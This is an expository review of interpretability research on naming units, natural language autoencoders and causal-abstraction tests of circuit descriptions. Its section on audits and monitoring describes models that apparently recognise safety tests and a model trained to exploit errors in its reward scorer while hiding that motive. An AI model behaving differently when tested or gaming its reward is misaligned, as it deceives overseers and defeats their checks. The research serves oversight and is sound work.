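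Their evidence on how few units a model needs came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more units that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. A full account of one prediction would therefore involve more units in a larger model, even if each had a good name.

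A name can also be useful without being complete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units by their automatic descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and what they added to the residual stream. These units detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the units' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods. These results give some support to both the presence and the use claims, but only for units the researchers chose because their descriptions suited the task.

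### Separate functions in shared units

Even if single units can't be named, larger parts of a layer's activity may have distinct functions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for them by transforming a layer's activations h with a matrix Q:

Q·h = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

They trained Q so that the numbers in z_A served one function and those in z_B another. They compared three kinds of matrix. The most restricted only sorts units into groups, the next rotates the activation space, and the most flexible can also stretch and skew it, within limits.

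Their clearest test used recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back in at every time step. From the 11 tasks the networks had learned, the researchers compared two with nothing obvious in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They removed z_A or z_B and scored how far each removal harmed one task and spared the other. They also applied the method to Swin-Base, an image transformer, looking for one part that held an image's content and another that held its artistic style. They measured how many times as often an image's nearest neighbours shared its style in the style part as in the content part, and the reverse for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

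| Network | Measure | Groups of units | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softplus units | Removal score | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Recurrent, tanh units | Removal score | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Swin-Base, style | Neighbour ratio | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, content | Neighbour ratio | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

In the network using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of units were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Removing directions in the tanh network shows that the two tasks are partly separate, whereas ablating groups of units would suggest that they share all their machinery. Bau and colleagues found the opposite in AlexNet, where a rotation destroyed most of the nameable units. But they rotated a ReLU network at random, while Saha and colleagues searched for a rotation that would reveal a separation.

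A more flexible matrix has more ways to produce a separation, which is a reason to be careful with the last column. The researchers tested on new data, ran control experiments, and concluded that the matrix reveals structure that was already there. For image and language models, they tested only which examples were neighbours and did not remove anything. Those results support the claim that style or syntax is present in a separate part of the activations, but not that the model uses it separately. In language models, syntax and meaning were separable at every depth, which is further evidence against a boundary between syntax layers and meaning layers.

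### Describing a whole activation in English

Natural language autoencoders describe an entire activation vector in a few sentences of English, so no one has to choose between units and directions or name the vector's parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to the company's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

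The system has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h from one layer, in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector, AR(z). It has the same layers as the original model up to the one that h came from. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

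L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead, because it outputs words, which can't change gradually as its weights change. Descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn a higher reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

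The verbaliser and the reconstructor both need initial training before they are trained on reconstruction. For this, another Claude model read passages of text and summarised what a language model would probably be processing at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to 0.6–0.8, with each doubling of the training steps adding roughly the same amount. About half of the final FVE therefore came from training on summaries written by a model that had never seen the activations.

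The warm start also keeps the descriptions readable. In early runs without it, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE rose. A penalty for moving too far from the initial writing style also helps. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

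During training, the descriptions became more informative on all five of the researchers' tests, one of which measured whether a reader could infer facts about a user. Some of the gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description was related to what the model did next. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

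They then rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model at the line break:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

h′ = h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the steering strength. When it was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

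The experiment supports the idea that a rhyme plan is present at the line break, but it is a weak test of the description. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have only made that word more likely. The difference between the two reconstructions would contain "mouse" and lack "rabbit" even if the original activation held no plan. When the researchers replaced the line-break activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning consistently produced "mouse".

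In a second experiment, the description did not contain the answer. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also revealed that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, that the steering vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. The model's original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

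### Right themes and wrong details

Natural language autoencoders often confabulate, meaning their descriptions include plausible but false details. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from Opus 4.6's descriptions and compare them with the input text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names, and specific details such as quotations were the least reliable. Most false claims were still related to the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as FVE rose.

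The researchers also looked for signs that a claim was false. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, but false claims may recur too, because one verbaliser describes all the tokens and may repeat a mistake when their activations are similar. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though this difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

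All of this evidence concerns claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Safety researchers care most about claims about the model's internal processing, such as a plan or a suspicion, and there is no text to check those against. If anything, the verbaliser's training prepared it less well for such claims, because its warm start used another model's guesses about what the network was processing.

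### How a false description can give a good reconstruction

A description only has to let the reconstructor tell one activation from another. Suppose there are two activations, one from a text about cats and one from a text about ships. If the verbaliser describes the cat text as about ships and the ship text as about cats, the reconstructor can learn this code and rebuild both vectors perfectly, so the loss is zero even though both descriptions are false.

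The warm start makes such a complete swap unlikely, but details can still be swapped. A description that names the wrong king still contains information about the country and the period that the reconstructor can use. This fits the finding that deleting false but relevant claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, but not whether the description is true of it.

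*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the difference directly, using activations from 40 conversations and a score based on reconstruction error.

| The true account against | How often the true account won |
|---|---|
| Accounts of other activations | 100% (320 of 320 comparisons) |
| Fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims | 56–64% |

Guessing would win half the comparisons in either row. Given a true account, the score also picked out the right activation from all 40 in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. The descriptions therefore contain plenty of information about their conversations, but the score barely detects when a true claim is replaced with a false one.

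Raw reconstruction scores can also look better than they are. Activations from unrelated texts often point in similar directions, so even a mismatched reconstruction gets some credit. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures this chance level, the floor, and rescales the cosine similarity between the real and rebuilt vectors:

rescaled score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the floor were 0.6, for example, a cosine of 0.9 would become 0.75. This correction removes the credit for resemblance that all activations share. It doesn't make the score sensitive to truth, so the paper judges faithfulness separately for each claim.

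Some information also has no effect on the reward. When a description is compatible with several activations, the reconstructor's best guess is their average. For example, if an activation were a single number instead of a vector, one description might fit −1 and 1 equally often, while another might fit 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. For both descriptions, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the reward gives no incentive to distinguish them, even though they describe different situations.

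Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore trained the verbaliser with a model of the whole range of activations that fit a description. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the benefits of ordinary training and slowed the growth of confabulation and bad writing. Confabulation grew in these models under ordinary training, whereas its rate stayed flat in Opus 4.6, but the two teams used different models and counted false claims differently.

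Training for longer does not reliably help either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, or show that a model had made something up without saying so. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but some later fell. Bazzani and Mossing improved the results by letting the verbaliser use activations from several layers and positions, and they also reduced the number of false claims.

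### Use in audits and monitoring

Because single claims in the descriptions are unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then checking these by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. For one such prompt, which contained little to suggest Russian, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they confirmed this by finding such examples.

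It is much harder to confirm that a model has recognised a safety test when its output doesn't mention one. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Steering the model towards or away from awareness changed the measure as expected, and making the prompts more realistic tended to lower it. Šekrst and Geld reply that the measure would change in the same way if it tracked artificial-looking prompts or the format of benchmarks. The results are good evidence that the activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that "evaluation awareness" is the right name for that difference.

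The percentages also depend on the counting rule. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

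Anthropic also tested the method in an auditing game, where an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive behind a model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Developers had trained the model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, and auditors with other tools in under 3%. The result depended on the layer. Descriptions of a layer near the middle included the scoring errors, but descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way through included only particular habits. The lack of a hidden motive in a description is therefore poor evidence that the model has none.

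The announcement's subtitle refers to turning "Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes this literally will treat a description as testimony, and will conclude that the model is innocent if the description mentions nothing wrong. McDermott's objection to calling a program loop "UNDERSTAND" applies here too, because the word "thoughts" assumes an answer to the question the tests are meant to settle.

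The verbaliser is also limited by compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Sparse autoencoders take much less compute to run, but their output is harder to use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. The researchers therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were mostly about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. However,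 it could pick out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones. The features that best identify a text therefore don't always describe it best, and judging descriptions by reconstruction has the same problem.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to research that could help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

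## A network for exclusive-or that fits many descriptions

A strict test will usually expose a wrong label, but several labels for the same units may all pass it. This happens even in networks trained on exclusive-or, which are small enough for researchers to search exhaustively. The test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes how a more complicated system works. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

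### Predicting the effect of a swap

The test has four steps:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task, including its intermediate variables.
2. Map each variable onto hidden activations, with a rule for reading the variable's value from them.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. Copy the activations for one variable from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
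4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

Researchers call the swap in step 3 an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching, but here the algorithm has to predict the result. The score is

interchange accuracy = pairs of inputs with matching answers after the swap / all pairs

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this score to measure how closely an imperfect algorithm approximates a network.

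The hand-built network for exclusive-or computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2, and is small enough to test by hand. Any y above 0.5 counts as the answer 1. The proposed algorithm has two variables, P ("at least one input is active") and Q ("both are active"), and answers 1 if P is true and Q is false. The proposed mapping pairs P with h1 and Q with h2.

With (1,1) as the base and (0,1) as the source, swapping Q in the algorithm leaves P true and makes Q false, so the answer changes from 0 to 1. In the network, h1 stays at 2 and h2 falls from 1 to 0, so y = 2 − 2·0 = 2, which also counts as 1. The four inputs give 16 base-source pairs for each variable, and the algorithm and the network agree on all 32 swaps.

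The test does reject some labels. For example, a probe can find "and" in h1. Suppose an algorithm stores "and" there and outputs 1 if at least one input is active and "and" is false. With (0,1) as the base and (0,0) as the source, "and" is false in both runs, so the algorithm predicts no change. But y falls from 1 to 0. This algorithm matches the network on only 6 of the 16 pairs.

One can also label h1 as the number of active inputs, C, instead of "or". An algorithm that answers 1 if C − 2·Q is above 0.5 also agrees with the network on all 32 swaps. Another algorithm has a single variable, "exactly one input is active", read from both units together. Swapping this variable means copying the whole hidden layer, so the network gives the source's answer, as the algorithm predicts. One can therefore say that the hidden layer detects "or" and "and", that it counts, or that it already contains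 the answer.

### Thousands of descriptions of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing descriptions of a trained network with two hidden layers of three units each. They listed every circuit, meaning every set of units and connections that links the inputs to the output. When they ran each circuit without the rest of the network, 85 still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the units' activations. Each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

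They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for units that behaved like the algorithms' variables under swaps. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange accuracy, and the two together had 159 different mappings to the network.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one reading, and fewer than 2% had only one mapping. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer descriptions, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, where the small final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

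Many of these descriptions differ very little, though. The paper lists all 24 descriptions of one circuit from another exclusive-or network, and they use only six different sets of thresholds. Descriptions with the same thresholds assign the same 0s and 1s to every unit for every input. For example, one unit with a threshold of 0.777 is labeled "or" in some descriptions and a copy of its first input in others. Its first input stands for "not both" and its second for "neither". "Or" and "copy" would give different outputs only if "not both" were false and "neither" were true, which is impossible.

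The same applies to some of the algorithms. Of 56 logical formulas for exclusive-or, four passed the swap test in that network. One combines "at least one" with "not both", and another rules out "both" and "neither". These two formulas use the same units with 0 and 1 exchanged.

The disagreement about location is more substantial. In the same network, "at least one" maps equally well to either of two units in the first hidden layer, so calling one of them "the 'or' unit" would be arbitrary. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

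### A mapping that can do all the work

In most trained networks, variables don't occupy separate units. Geiger and his co-authors trained a network to take two pairs of objects and output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. They couldn't find these two checks in any groups of units, but found them after rotating the activation space.

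Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation by gradient descent until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. If φ is the mapping, a swap now has three stages:

1. Compute φ(h) for the base and the source.
2. Replace the base's entries for one variable with the source's.
3. Apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, to get activations that the network can continue from.

A rotation is only one kind of reversible mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can reach perfect interchange accuracy on any network that meets five conditions:

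- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all finite texts do.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that the activations identify the input. A complex enough mapping φ can therefore carry out the algorithm in place of the network. It can work like a lookup table, finding the value of each variable for that input and writing it into the entry reserved for that variable. The third condition ensures that some activations lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so φ⁻¹ can look them up after a swap. The spare units preserve the information that later steps need.

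The hand-built exclusive-or network doesn't meet the second condition, because the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden activations. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly do meet it, if we ignore rounding.

They also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice. The task was to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, whether the giver is the first or second person named, and answers with the other person. They used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. They trained a separate reversible network on a million swaps to serve as φ.

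With this mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% for models of all four sizes with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the theorem didn't guarantee that a suitable mapping existed. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

Learning a mapping isn't always this easy. On the task with two pairs of objects, one algorithm stored the first object and worked out the answer from there. Its accuracy stayed near chance (50%), even with a non-linear φ. When the researchers reduced the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, φ fitted over 99% of the smaller set, so φ probably lacked the capacity for the full lookup table.

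### Allowing only simple mappings

The most direct response is to restrict φ, usually to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues have good evidence that this helps, based on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task used three pairs of objects, and the answer was "yes" if the second pair matched and the first or third pair also matched. One algorithm checks "first and second" and "second and third", then combines the results with "or". The other checks "first or third", then combines the result with the second pair using "and".

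One network was trained to follow the first algorithm, using the method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which trains a network to give the answers an algorithm predicts after swaps. With a linear φ, the first algorithm scored about 100% on this network and the second about 75%. On a network trained to follow the second algorithm, the first scored about 65%. With a non-linear φ, both algorithms scored nearly 100% on both networks.

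However, a linear map will miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks can store sequences nonlinearly, but Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, know of no example of such storage in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map φ may be. They compare this problem with the unresolved dispute about how powerful a probe should be.

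Linear maps can also give false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an added unit that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra unit's activation g is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and that the verb direction n is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". If φ maps a variable to the direction halfway between the two, a swap changes n to

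n_new = n_base + ½·[(g_source − g_base) + (n_source − n_base)]

With "the man next to the counter" as the base and "the woman next to the counter" as the source, n_new = −1 + ½·(6 + 0) = 2, and the verb changes to "are". The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses the unit that records gender. The researchers found real cases like this in subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a description to be faithful.

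### Asking for predictions on new inputs

In a different reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement a great many algorithms under a permissive mapping, because each mapping offers a way to control the network. But they argue that few of these algorithms explain much, since a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untested inputs.

One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. It checks whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four objects, so no part of it checks the second pair. Comparing those two results still shows whether the second pair matches, and under a suitable mapping the circuit counts as an implementation of the two-step algorithm. A system that really checked each pair could use the same comparison for a new kind of object, such as arrows, as soon as it could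 tell them apart, but there is no reason to expect this of the circuit.

The strongest support for this reply comes from Sutter and colleagues' own experiment with names. When they tested the mappings on names not used in training, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear mapping still scored 100% and the linear one did reasonably well. The success with random weights therefore seems to have depended on memorised names.

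A new input can also distinguish between descriptions of the hand-built network that agree on the four ordinary inputs. For (2,0), only one input is active, so "at least one but not both" predicts 1. Counting the active inputs also predicts 1, since C is 1 and Q is false. If C is instead the total, x1 + x2, and Q means that the total is at least 2, the prediction is 2 − 2·1 = 0. The network gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0, so only the description based on the total predicts the output correctly.

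Whether this settles the matter depends on what the label is for. Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so someone who cares only about those has no new cases to predict. For language models, the difficulty is choosing which new inputs to test, because a mapping that works for unfamiliar names may still fail for other kinds of sentence.

### Choosing the simplest, or keeping several

Preferring the simplest description would rule out many needlessly complicated ones. It also has some theoretical appeal, since Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn compact solutions and that these generalise better. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different account. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025),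 a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

The remaining option is to accept several descriptions and judge each by how useful it is for prediction or control. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. This means giving up the claim that one description is the network's actual mechanism.

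This is a small loss if the alternatives are interchangeable, but the evidence is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures implemented the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make when looking for a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If they are not, a developer who files one circuit with a regulator as the explanation of a model's behaviour should tell the regulator that it was chosen from several.

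Larger models are unlikely to remove the problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, different circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some must add up to nearly the same output. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

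A modest claim is also much easier to verify than a claim of uniqueness. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single example can show that some circuit of a given size produces a behaviour. Researchers have to rule out every smaller circuit to show that none of them can produce it. Likewise, 32 successful swaps show that "or" is a workable label for h1 on the four ordinary inputs, but not that it is the only one, because the counter passes the same 32.
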